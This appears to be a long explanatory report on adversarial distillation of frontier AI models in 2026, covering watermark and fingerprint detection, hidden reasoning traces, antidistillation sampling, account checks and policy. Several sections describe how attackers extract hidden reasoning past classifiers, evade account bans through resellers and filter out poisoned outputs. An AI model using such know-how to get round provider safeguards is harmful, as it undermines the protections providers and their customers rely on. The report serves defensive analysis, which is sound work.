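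Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from the public library Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships their test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the relationships that existed. On the larger of their two benchmarks, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of relationships found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, a test can detect very slight similarities, including ones that have nothing to do with descent.

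The choice of controls mattered more. With only four random controls on that benchmark, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real. A coding model agrees more with another coding model than with general ones, so an investigator needs controls that do the same kind of work as the models being tested.

These figures don't apply directly to distillation campaigns. Nikolić and colleagues looked for models made by modifying another model's weights. A lab that distils Claude through an API starts from its own weights, and may change them only slightly. The test would probably identify Qwen rather than Gemini if applied to the *s1* student, which began as Qwen2.5 and trained on Gemini's reasoning.

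Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test specifically for distillation. They train one set of "shadow" models on the teacher's reasoning and another on ordinary reference answers, then check which set's ability to predict the teacher's reasoning is closer to the suspect's. The test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but it was tried on only one teacher and one family of small students. Training realistic shadows for a model the size of Kimi K3 would be extremely expensive.

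### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make its outputs easier to trace by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine a "green list" of tokens, perhaps a quarter of the vocabulary, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Someone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

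A student trained on watermarked text picks up a weak version of the watermark's preference for "green" tokens. If 25% of the student's tokens would be green by chance and 25.2% are, the excess is too small to detect in 1,000 tokens (z ≈ 0.15) but clear in a million (z ≈ 4.6).

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained an older Llama on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama 2 model. With access to the student's weights, they detected traces of the watermark with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training data was watermarked. When they could see only the student's text, they needed about 10% of the data to be watermarked and roughly 10,000 queries.

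Counting repeated token sequences as new evidence badly distorted the statistics, giving an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen watermarked text. With the repeats removed, such models averaged 0.42 to 0.46, close to the expected 0.5.

Further training weakens the trace. After a second round of training on human-written text, a typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a lab can deliberately eliminate inherited watermarks, and that mixing data from several teachers weakens them even when nobody tries to remove them.

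Newer methods look for subtler traces. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, collect text from the suspect, and from the teacher under its real key and under many decoy keys that it has never used in public. For each collection, they calculate how training on it would change the weights of a small, unrelated model. They subtract the changes that any model's text would cause, then rank the keys by how closely the remaining change matches the suspect's. With M decoys,

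p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (M + 1)

If a model wasn't trained on the teacher's output, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to match it best, so if the real key comes first among 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. At that false positive rate, the method detected 79% of students with the easiest type of watermark and 45% with the hardest, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the 2024 method. The largest student had 8.2 billion parameters, so the rates could be quite different for a leading commercial model. Continued training on clean text can also make the trace harder to detect from the student's answers.

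*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed around what a student is most likely to learn, rather than one meant for other purposes, and reports stronger detection with little loss of quality. Like any watermark, it works only if the provider marked the text before a lab collected it. Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The campaigns that Anthropic dates to July or earlier predate this watermark, so it cannot settle the disputes over Qwen 3.7 or Kimi K3.

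### How an innocent model can fail

A small p-value makes coincidence unlikely, but a student can resemble a teacher without a distillation campaign. Both may have trained on the same web pages or learned from the same older model. The student may also have trained on a public dataset that someone else built from the teacher's answers.

Such datasets are common. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, traced the published sources of four open model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The developers had not known about some of them. One model, DR Tulu, was trained on data that originated with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and came through another project's dataset. A perfectly accurate test could find Claude's influence in DR Tulu, but the result would not show that its developers had run a campaign against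 Claude.

If one innocent model in ten has trained on a dataset of this kind, and the test flags all of them, its false positive rate is about 10%, even if the p-value is 0.0007. If one suspect in ten is guilty and the test flags every guilty one, only about half of the models it flags will be guilty.

The methods differ in how well they deal with these explanations, and in what they require.

| Method | Needed from the teacher | Needed from the student | Innocent explanations it can reduce |
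|---|---|---|---|
| False names, similar answers | Ordinary answers | Text | None |
| Grammar classifier | Ordinary answers | Text | Habits that all the candidates share |
| Earlier version | Answers, with any reasoning the student learned from | Token probabilities and an earlier version | Anything the earlier version had already learned |
| Control models | Ordinary answers | Next tokens | Web data and ancestry that the controls share |
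| Shadow models | Reasoning traces | Token probabilities | Similarity from learning the same task |
| Watermark | A watermark added in advance, and its key | Text, or weights for a stronger test | Shared web data and ancestry without the watermark |

None of these methods can by itself rule out a public dataset as the source of the teacher's text, because a student trained on such a dataset really did train on that text. Traces of a very new teacher are more suspicious, since public datasets contain little text from a model released only a few weeks earlier. The training may also have been permitted. Rawat and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's final version of QwQ-32B had learned from R1, which DeepSeek's licence allows.

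A provider can make a much stronger case if it has already linked the accounts in a campaign and kept the responses it sent them, because it can then test whether the student learned from those particular responses. Using the exact training text and the student's weights, Sander and colleagues obtained p-values below 10⁻³⁰ when only 1% of the student's data came from the teacher. A real lab discards many of its exchanges, as the *s1* project did when it kept about one in 59. In a related experiment, where 5% of the student's data came from the teacher, the p-value was still below 10⁻⁶ when only 1% of the recorded responses had been used in training. Such a result would connect the accounts to the model, although the lab might have bought the responses from whoever ran the accounts.

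## Making outputs less useful for training

By the time outsiders can test a finished student model, its developer has usually had the training data for months. A provider loses less to a campaign it detects late if its outputs were poor training material from the start. The provider can withhold the most valuable part of each response, or alter the response so that a student model learns less from it. It can do either without knowing which organisation sent the request.

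### Protecting the reasoning

Providers most often hide the model's reasoning trace and give the customer a summary of it with the full answer. They do this for every customer from the first request, so even a campaign that goes unnoticed for six months collects only answers and summaries, as long as the traces stay hidden. According to Tom's Hardware, outside researchers reported a flaw in 2026 that had let people recover hidden reasoning from several providers' models, and the providers fixed it.

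To protect the traces, OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, while still explaining their answers to customers who ask for ordinary reasons. Classifiers check incoming requests for such attempts, and others check the model's output, including the data it passes to software tools. OKDIARIO reports that the newest models also tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it.

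OpenAI tested these safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, which it introduced on 17 November 2026. Automated attackers based on six models tried to extract the model's reasoning, adapting their approach to its responses. In one test they sought the reasoning behind an earlier request, and in the other the reasoning behind the current one. The table gives their average success rates and the number of attempts a lab would need at each rate to collect 1,000 traces, the number the *s1* project used, or 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used for its small student models.

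| Reasoning sought | Safeguards | Success rate | Attempts for 1,000 traces | Attempts for 800,000 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | Original | 54.0% | 1,900 | 1.5 million |
| Earlier request | Updated | 0.2% | 500,000 | 400 million |
| Current request | Original | 22.9% | 4,400 | 3.5 million |
| Current request | Updated | 0.9% | 111,000 | 89 million |

A lab sending 640,000 requests a day, Alibaba's average in the June letter, could still make 111,000 attempts in about four hours. But ordinary customers rarely ask for hidden reasoning, so each attempt is evidence against the account that makes it. If the provider bans an account after six attempts, as in the earlier example based on Gemini, a lab would have lost about 310 accounts to get 1,000 traces under the original safeguards. Under the updated ones, it would lose about 18,500, even if it sought only the reasoning behind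 current requests, which is now easier to extract.

These results are averages from OpenAI's own test. The 0.2% average could come from one attacker succeeding 1.2% of the time and the other five always failing. A real lab would use its best method and could spend months looking for a better one. The 54% also doesn't measure how often the July campaign against OpenAI succeeded, because GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

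On 12 October 2026, Anthropic estimated from real traffic that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, The Straits Times reported. The safeguards include limits on moving reasoning between accounts and a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

Collecting the same number of traces takes ten times as long after a 99% cut as after a 90% cut. Suppose a lab working at Alibaba's peak rate had been getting a trace from every exchange. After a 90% cut, it could still collect 800,000 traces in just under three days, before most providers would notice. A 99% cut would stretch that to 27 days, as long as OpenAI took to stop the July campaign.

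Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, so the estimate would be too optimistic if its classifiers missed a new method. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic acknowledges that it does not know how long the safeguards will work against new techniques.

### How much a student loses without the traces

OpenAI also tested how much difference the teacher's hidden reasoning makes to a student. It was worried that a model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might learn skills that are also useful for attacks, without the teacher's safeguards. It trained one copy of a pretrained model on the teacher's final responses, tool use and reasoning summaries, all of which customers normally see. It trained a second copy on the same material plus the exact reasoning traces.

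After this first round of training, the student with the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, and most of the advantage disappeared. OKDIARIO reports that the student with the traces led only when it could use the most computing power tested, and lost when both had less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* puts the same result more favourably, saying the advantage "persisted at higher inference budgets", meaning when the models could use more computing to work on an answer.

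OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The result gives that conclusion some support, because the traces still helped when the model worked for a long time, and someone attacking a well-defended system would probably let it do so. But a lab that wants a cheap coding assistant might do just as well with the summaries. Both students in the experiment had learned from the teacher, so the result does not show how much either would have lost without any of the teacher's outputs.

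In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They argue that researchers have been testing defences too early, right after the student trains on the teacher's outputs. A serious competitor would then use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek and other developers do with their own models. In nearly all their experiments, reinforcement learning alone produced a more accurate model than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced the most accurate one.

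Reinforcement learning needs the student to solve a problem at least occasionally, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Suppose a student has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Over 16 attempts, it has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once. If mediocre training data raises the chance per attempt to 2%, the chance over 16 attempts becomes 28%, and if excellent data raises it to 5%, the chance becomes 56%. The student with the excellent data starts ahead, but both now succeed often enough to improve through reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues measured the chance of success over many attempts and found that distillation raised it more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why the two work well together.

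They also found that, after reinforcement learning, students trained with the help of summaries and answers were about as good as students trained on full traces. They told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results before publishing.

Because of computing limits, the combined experiments used only student models with up to 3 billion parameters, so the gap might close more slowly, or not at all, in a leading commercial model. The additional training also takes money and computing power. A lab short of chips may not be able to do enough of it to make up for poorer data, in which case hiding the traces would still slow it down.

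Summaries are also less useful to honest customers. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the full trace may show the mistaken assumption that led to it, while a summary may leave it out. Providers could protect themselves further by shortening the answers, but Javaheri and colleagues argue that removing steps from a proof would hurt the mathematician who asked for it as much as the distiller, because the mathematician needs every step.

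### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show customers a model's reasoning without giving competitors good training data. The method shifts the teacher model's token probabilities so that the teacher still writes plausible text and solves the problem, but a student model trained on that text gets worse at the task.

The provider doesn't know what student a competitor will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. It first works out g, the direction in which changing the proxy's weights θ would most quickly increase its errors on a chosen task. It then makes a second copy of the proxy, with its weights moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. For each candidate token, it calculates

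Δ(token) = [log p(token; θ + εg) − log p(token; θ)] / ε

If Δ is positive, the damaged copy considers the token more likely than the original proxy does. A student that learns to produce such tokens will tend to move in the same harmful direction. The teacher therefore chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp[log p_teacher(token) / τ + λ Δ(token)]

Here τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. When λ is zero, the teacher behaves normally.

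Suppose the teacher is choosing between three tokens at a temperature of 1, and λΔ is 0 for the first token and 1 for the other two.

| Token | Normal probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 0 | 35.6% |
| B | 39.9% | 1 | 64.3% |
| C | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2% |

The teacher now usually picks B, which was already a reasonable choice. It still almost never picks C, although C would harm the student just as much. A much higher λ would make C more common, but the text would start to get worse.

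Calculating g takes a lot of computation, but the provider only has to do it once. After that, each token requires two extra calculations with the proxy. The exact method would take much more computation, because it would need a separate test for every token in the vocabulary. Still, two extra calculations per token would add a noticeable amount of computation for a provider that generates trillions of tokens.

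Savani and colleagues tried the method on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student had about 3 billion each. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the poisoning worked on a student that differed from the one the provider had prepared for. The student ended up worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's outputs, while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Raising the temperature had the same effect on the student, but the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

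Weaker poisoning does less damage. In a talk titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, one of the researchers said that when the teacher's accuracy was 80%, the student's fell from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked reasonable, but it contained odd fragments, such as computer protocol codes in a problem about schoolchildren's money. He expected that a distiller could get around the method with filters.

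A test that measures only accuracy can miss this kind of damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the teacher sometimes switched to another language halfway through its reasoning on an English question. Its final answer was still correct, but a customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would have been badly served, and the whole purpose of the method was to let customers see that reasoning.

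Clumsy alterations are also easier for a distiller to spot and remove. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to avoid this by changing only a few influential parts of each trace. It treats the problem as a game in which the provider has to allow for a distiller who inspects the data.

Even if the collector removes nothing, reinforcement learning can undo much of the poisoning. Javaheri and colleagues trained students with 0.5 billion parameters on traces with three levels of poisoning, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three levels hurt the students at first. After reinforcement learning, the students given the two weaker levels had almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the poisoned data had still helped them.

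Only the strongest poisoning had a lasting effect, and it left the teacher nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues thought a provider would probably not accept even a 10% loss. That seems right for a commercial model, since customers could switch to a competitor that hadn't poisoned its outputs. A larger student might respond differently, but no published test of antidistillation sampling described here used a student close to the size of a model like Kimi K3.

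### Altered answers for suspected campaigns

A provider can avoid harming most of its customers by altering responses only for accounts it suspects of distillation. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI list this among three steps that American developers should take immediately. They describe it as subtly changing responses to suspected distillers to reduce what the distillers gain.

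Making the answers slightly worse has two advantages over banning the accounts. A lab notices a ban at once and can replace the account through a reseller within hours, but it may keep paying for degraded answers and later train on them. The provider also doesn't need to be as certain as it would for a ban, so it can act sooner.

However, acting on weaker evidence harms more innocent customers. In the earlier example, the provider needed about 575 requests to reach odds of 99 to 1, but 345 to reach even odds. If it started altering answers at even odds, each campaign account would get about 230 fewer good responses. But if 1,000 of its million accounts belonged to campaigns, about 1,000 innocent customers would also receive altered answers, compared with about 10 at odds of 99 to 1.

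A banned customer can complain, but one who gets subtly wrong code may not find out until the program fails, and may then blame their own engineers. Companies that run benchmarks are especially likely to receive degraded outputs, because their requests look much like a distiller's. They might conclude that the model is worse than it is, or publish the misleading scores.

Altered answers can also reach people who have no account with the provider, such as the customers whose requests DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly forwarded to Claude. If Anthropic had altered those replies, it would have sent bad code to developers who probably did not know they were using Claude. A hidden error in a government system could have serious consequences.

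Subtle changes also might not get past an experienced lab. According to the same advisory, Chinese developers use sophisticated quality checks to detect such defenses. A lab that collects code can run it and discard what fails, and DeepSeek kept only correct responses when it built the training set for its small student models. A slightly wrong grade would be harder to catch, so altered answers might work better against a lab that uses the teacher to score another model's work.

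If the lab catches the altered answers, the defence slows the lab down and raises its expenses but does not damage the student model. Suppose the provider alters half its responses and the lab discards every altered one. At 640,000 exchanges a day, the lab would need 60 hours instead of 30 to collect 800,000 good examples. That delay would hardly matter to a campaign that has several weeks before anyone notices it.

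Blocking a suspicious request is more honest than answering it badly, but it can cost customers money. Clubic reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude generated no response. This makes it more expensive to try one extraction method after another, but legitimate customers can also be charged. If Anthropic's false positive rate of up to 0.1% applies to requests, a company that sends a million a month could have as many as 1,000 blocked by mistake and pay for some of them.

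Several developers have also had to rework their software to fit the new limits on conversations and reasoning traces. Anthropic bears some of the cost too, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But customers can see when a request is blocked, so mistakes are much easier to find and correct than if answers were secretly altered.

### Zhipu and the older Claude model

Distillers deterred by one model's safeguards may switch to a less protected model. Anthropic says Zhipu wanted Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities, gave up on the model because of its safeguards, and turned to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was four months older, and Anthropic still sold it.

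The safeguards may not have been the only reason for the switch. The Commerce Department's restrictions kept Fable 5 offline for much of June, so Zhipu would have needed another model then regardless of the safeguards. The US agencies' advisory says that by mid-2026 Zhipu had also distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it had not been relying on Claude alone.

If Anthropic's explanation is right, the safeguards kept Fable 5's most dangerous abilities from Zhipu, but they could withhold only what Fable 5 offered beyond the best alternative. Losing that evidently did not stop Zhipu from building a capable model. In its October post, Anthropic said Zhipu had extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. According to The Tribune, the post cited an assessment by the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which found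 that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work and could build complete exploits.

The assessment does not show how much of that ability came from distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on Anthropic's October accusation.

A provider can make switching to its older models less rewarding by protecting them as well. OpenAI says it is adding some of GPT-6.2's safeguards to GPT-6 Astra. A provider could also withdraw its older models, but many customers have built products around them. Neither measure stops a lab from training on responses it has already saved, or on responses from capable open models that anyone may use as teachers.

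RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably wouldn't remove the incentive to distil, even if they made distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse. It suggests that governments may need broader policies. Zhipu's behaviour fits that view, since it switched teacher models and kept distilling. But a safeguard that doesn't deter a lab can still benefit the provider if the lab gets fewer traces or has to learn from an older model.

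Some of that benefit comes from pushing distillers towards other providers. IBTimes UK, citing a report in The Information based on unnamed sources, wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its protection of Claude's reasoning and they considered OpenAI's defences looser. The two labs allegedly relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Neither the labs nor OpenAI had confirmed this when IBTimes UK published its article.

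## Checking customers and sharing signals between providers

When one provider tightens its defences, a distiller can open new accounts or move to another company's models. Providers might catch the next campaign sooner by verifying who is behind an account before it sends many requests. They might also save each other time by sharing what they have already found. Providers did more of both in 2026, but resellers make their money by hiding the information that both measures rely on.

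### What an identity check establishes

An identity check usually requires a passport or similar document, and sometimes a live image of the holder's face. If it works, it shows that a real person is behind the account and makes it harder for that person to return after a ban. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking API customers for government ID before giving them access to some of its most advanced models, and let each ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. A reseller that wanted 1,000 verified organisations at once would need about 1,000 people's documents.

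But the check does not show who the person works for. Uren, citing Zilan Qian's profile of the reseller trade in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes intermediaries who supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If forgeries fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the check in person. Companies can also hide their connections, as MiniMax allegedly did with its shell company. Anthropic also refuses to sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so it would need to find out who owns a business customer as well as who signed the form.

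Even a check that resellers can get past makes accounts more expensive. Suppose a reseller pays $5 for an unverified account and $50 for a verified one, and a lab wants 800,000 exchanges. These prices are invented, but the numbers of exchanges per account are averages from Alibaba's campaign in the June letter and from Moonshot's relayed requests.

| Exchanges per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $50 each |
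|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 696 | $3,480 | $34,800 |
| 56 | 14,286 | $71,430 | $714,300 |

Verifying customers multiplies the cost by 10, and stopping accounts sooner multiplies it by about 20. A company the size of Alibaba could still afford the highest figure, but a smaller lab might hesitate.

Anthropic verifies the identity of only some customers. It says its systems can require identification when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, and that it bans accounts that don't provide it. Most customers avoid the check, but a campaign may collect many of the model's outputs before triggering it.

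Some warning signs are visible almost immediately. Anthropic describes a reseller's newly opened account, registered with a randomly generated email address. Its operator logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Within days, more than a dozen unrelated customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through the account. Requiring identification at the first login might have prevented most of that traffic.

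In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts. These accounts often come with cheaper or less restricted access, so an account opened by a fake student or start-up can be worth more to a reseller than an ordinary one.

### Limits that rise with trust

A provider can also limit new accounts to a few requests and raise the limit as it learns more about the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have long given API customers higher limits as they spend more, but spending is a poor measure of trustworthiness because a well-funded lab can afford it. The account's age, a verified owner and a record of ordinary use would be harder to buy.

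If Alibaba's accounts had each been limited to 50 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 60,000 accounts instead of about 3,500 to reach its peak daily volume.

Limits also make accounts harder to judge, because each one sends fewer requests. At 50 requests a day, an account would take more than 11 days to send the 575 requests needed in the earlier example, compared with 16 hours at Alibaba's peak rate. Limits therefore work best for a provider that can also link accounts. Otherwise they may only encourage labs to spread their requests more thinly, as Moonshot seems to have done.

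A reseller can prepare for such limits by opening accounts months in advance and using them normally until the limits rise. It can also use API keys stolen from established customers, whose accounts may have high limits and a good record. A provider would therefore need to lower an account's limit when the account's usage changes suddenly.

OpenAI applies much stricter conditions to Daybreak, its programme for advanced cybersecurity work. According to The Next Web, members must verify their identity, accept restrictions on use and make legal declarations. Since 1 September 2026, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. This makes it harder to share an account by giving out its password, although a member could still relay other people's requests.

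These conditions suit a small group of specialists who want unusually dangerous capabilities. Distillation campaigns mostly target ordinary coding and reasoning, which a provider also sells to millions of people who would not accept the same checks.

### Customers who come through another company

A model developer's customer checks do not cover people who buy access through another company, such as a cloud platform. The platform may know who is paying, while the developer knows what a distillation campaign looks like, so neither can easily identify a campaign alone. The developer could require the platform to check customers to the same standard, give each one a consistent identifier, and cut off any customer the developer reports.

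OpenAI already lets software companies attach a coded identifier for each of their users to requests. If an aggregator does this honestly, OpenAI can block one user without cutting off the others. A dishonest aggregator could give every request a new identifier, so the provider would still need to check the aggregator itself.

In response to the July campaign, OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts that had used the providers' services. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own products. That suggests some partners had weaker protections at the time, and a distiller would have had good reason to seek out those partners.

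### What weekly account bans can show

OpenAI said on 20 November 2026 that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. According to OKDIARIO, the company also said the pace had risen considerably over the summer, and that it acts against a whole network of accounts once it confirms a violation.

A large number of bans can mean that the provider is finding campaigns, that operators are replacing accounts easily, or both. If operators replace every account they lose, then

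accounts removed per week = active accounts × 7 / average lifetime in days

If a provider removes 10,000 accounts a week, about 1,400 could be active at any time and last a day each, or about 43,000 could be active and last a month each. The second case is much worse for the provider.

It would be more useful to know how much each account collects before the provider stops it. The table combines two possible weekly totals with averages from Anthropic's disclosures. The middle row comes from Anthropic's February report of 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

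| Exchanges per account | Total if 5,000 accounts are removed | Total if 50,000 are removed |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| 670 | 3.4 million | 34 million |
| 1,150 | 5.8 million | 58 million |

A provider that removes 50,000 accounts after 56 exchanges each loses fewer exchanges to distillers (2.8 million) than one that removes 5,000 accounts after 670 each (3.35 million). OpenAI has not published the number of exchanges per account, so readers cannot tell from its enforcement figures whether distillers are collecting more or less than before.

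The summer increase suggests that bans alone were not driving distillers away. If operators had been unable to replace their banned accounts, OpenAI should eventually have run out of accounts to remove. But OpenAI may also have become better at finding them, and the July cluster of more than 15,000 users could alone explain a very busy week. Distillers may also have moved to OpenAI from Anthropic.

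Anthropic's total of tens of thousands of banned accounts is just as hard to interpret, because The Straits Times does not give the period it covers. Banning Alibaba's first pool of accounts was successful enforcement, but Alibaba easily replaced them by moving to its second pool.

### What providers can exchange

Companies can help one another link accounts by sharing technical details, known as indicators, from campaigns they have found.

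| Indicator | What it can connect | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Accounts with the same payer | The payer uses stolen or virtual cards, or the companies store card data in different forms |
| Network details | Accounts using the same servers or proxies | Addresses change, and innocent people may share them |
| Prompt patterns | Requests from the same software or dataset | The lab rewords the prompt, or a popular public tool uses it too |

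Alibaba's first pool of accounts shows how operators make the first two indicators less reliable. Anthropic says the accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections. If one provider sent another a list of those connections' IP addresses, the second provider might ban the people living in those homes.

A prompt pattern can remain useful for longer. Another provider that received the wording of Alibaba's fixed prompt could have searched for it at once. Sharing a pattern is also riskier, because if the wording leaks, the lab running the campaign learns which part of its software to change.

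Zhipu's cybersecurity campaign shows how much two providers can gain by comparing records. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned public vulnerability data into practice challenges, had another American developer's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. The other developer could see someone solving security exercises, as many students do, and Anthropic could see someone grading answers, which is also common. But Zhipu had to send Claude the other model's outputs for grading, so the same text would appear in both providers' records.

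Anthropic therefore probably had text in its logs that the other developer could have matched to particular accounts. The two companies could have done this without exchanging the text itself, by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a passage of text, and it is very difficult to turn back into the original. Changing one character of the passage changes the hash completely, so they would have had to use short passages in case Zhipu had edited the answers. Anthropic has not said whether it compared records with the other developer this way.

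A less specific warning also saves time. If a tip raised the odds that an account belonged to a campaign from 1 in 1,000 to about even, the provider in the earlier example would need to see another 230 requests instead of 575.

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers and platforms so that no single one can detect them. Warnings between providers have to arrive quickly, because a list of network addresses that arrives a week later may point to accounts the operator has already abandoned.

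Sharing can also spread mistakes. Suppose four providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of customers, independently. If each automatically copied the others' bans, almost 0.4% of customers would lose access to all four. A provider that treats a warning as a reason to investigate would avoid most of that harm, but would take longer to act.

### The Frontier Model Forum and government channels

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. OpenAI has not said when it gave its findings on the July campaign to the Forum and to government channels, so outsiders cannot tell how long other providers went without a warning during the 64 days before publication.

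The Frontier Model Forum also gives companies a common vocabulary. Its February brief describes five methods of adversarial distillation, including asking a model to criticise a piece of reasoning and asking it to explain how it grades answers. The Forum warns that all five have harmless uses. An alert that names a method but gives no evidence about the accounts would therefore help very little.

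The Forum is meant for developers of the most advanced models. Its members include large cloud companies that also develop models, but many aggregators and payment companies do not belong. The three agencies want a wider exchange. In their advisory, they tell American AI companies to correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, and call for cooperation between industry, the US government and allied countries.

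The government might contribute information that no provider can see, such as who controls a shell company. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, reports that the White House planned in April to share what it knew with AI companies and help them coordinate. If the information came from secret sources, the government might be able to name a lab but not share the details a provider needs to find the lab's accounts.

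### Privacy and competition law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies that exchange indicators of a cybersecurity threat and exempts those exchanges from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

The act may cover only some distillation. Its definition of a threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service. Using stolen API keys probably counts as a threat, but a lab paying for an account under its own name and training on the answers might not. Congress also let the act lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it that November only for a limited period, so companies cannot treat its protection as permanent.

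The act does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. A suspected distiller is usually a competitor of the companies sharing the warning, so they would run a greater legal risk by agreeing to refuse it service than by sharing technical evidence and each making its own decision.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a network address or account identifier can be personal data. The regulation accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to use such data, but a company can share only what that purpose requires.

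### Measures in Washington

Maldonado writes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that policymakers responded quickly and were right to take the threat seriously. Uren was much less impressed, noting that the April White House memo promised to share information, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but did not commit the government to any penalty.

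Uren cites a Reuters report that in mid-June the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List. American suppliers generally need a licence to sell controlled goods and technology to companies on that list. By 3 July, when Uren's article appeared, the administration had not added them because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

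Later that month, Trump officials threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). The September advisory cannot impose penalties on labs or require providers to act.

Congress has heard testimony and received the letters from OpenAI and Anthropic. These can lead to legislation, but they do not themselves impose duties on anyone.

China has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States uses the distillation allegations to contain Chinese AI developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The threat makes sanctions a matter of trade policy as well as AI policy. OpenAI's Brockman told reporters in July that the public was right to care about distillation, but he described the solution as mainly technical.

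### Whether resellers can outlast enforcement

In a July article published by Lawfare, Uren argues that the reseller economy will survive whatever the government does short of an outright ban. Besides labs, its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, so resellers would still have a business if every lab stopped distilling. Uren calls the saved conversations that labs buy a "wonderful by-product" for the resellers.

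Chinese customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers offer these prices partly by collecting free credits, splitting a subscription among several people and selling the conversations. Uren expects them to find new methods whenever providers block the old ones, because they can make so much money.

Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts supports him. But resellers' discounts depend partly on things providers control. Suppose a conversation costs $1 at the official price and a reseller charges 20 cents. If the provider cut off free credits and stolen cards, the reseller would have to make up the other 80 cents elsewhere. A lab might pay the extra 80 cents for a long programming session, but probably not for help with a student's essay. Shared subscriptions would remain a cheap source, since a flat fee can buy far more use than the same money spent on the API.

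Uren also mentions that some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly supply a cheaper one. A lab that bought records of those conversations might unknowingly train on outputs from a weaker model.

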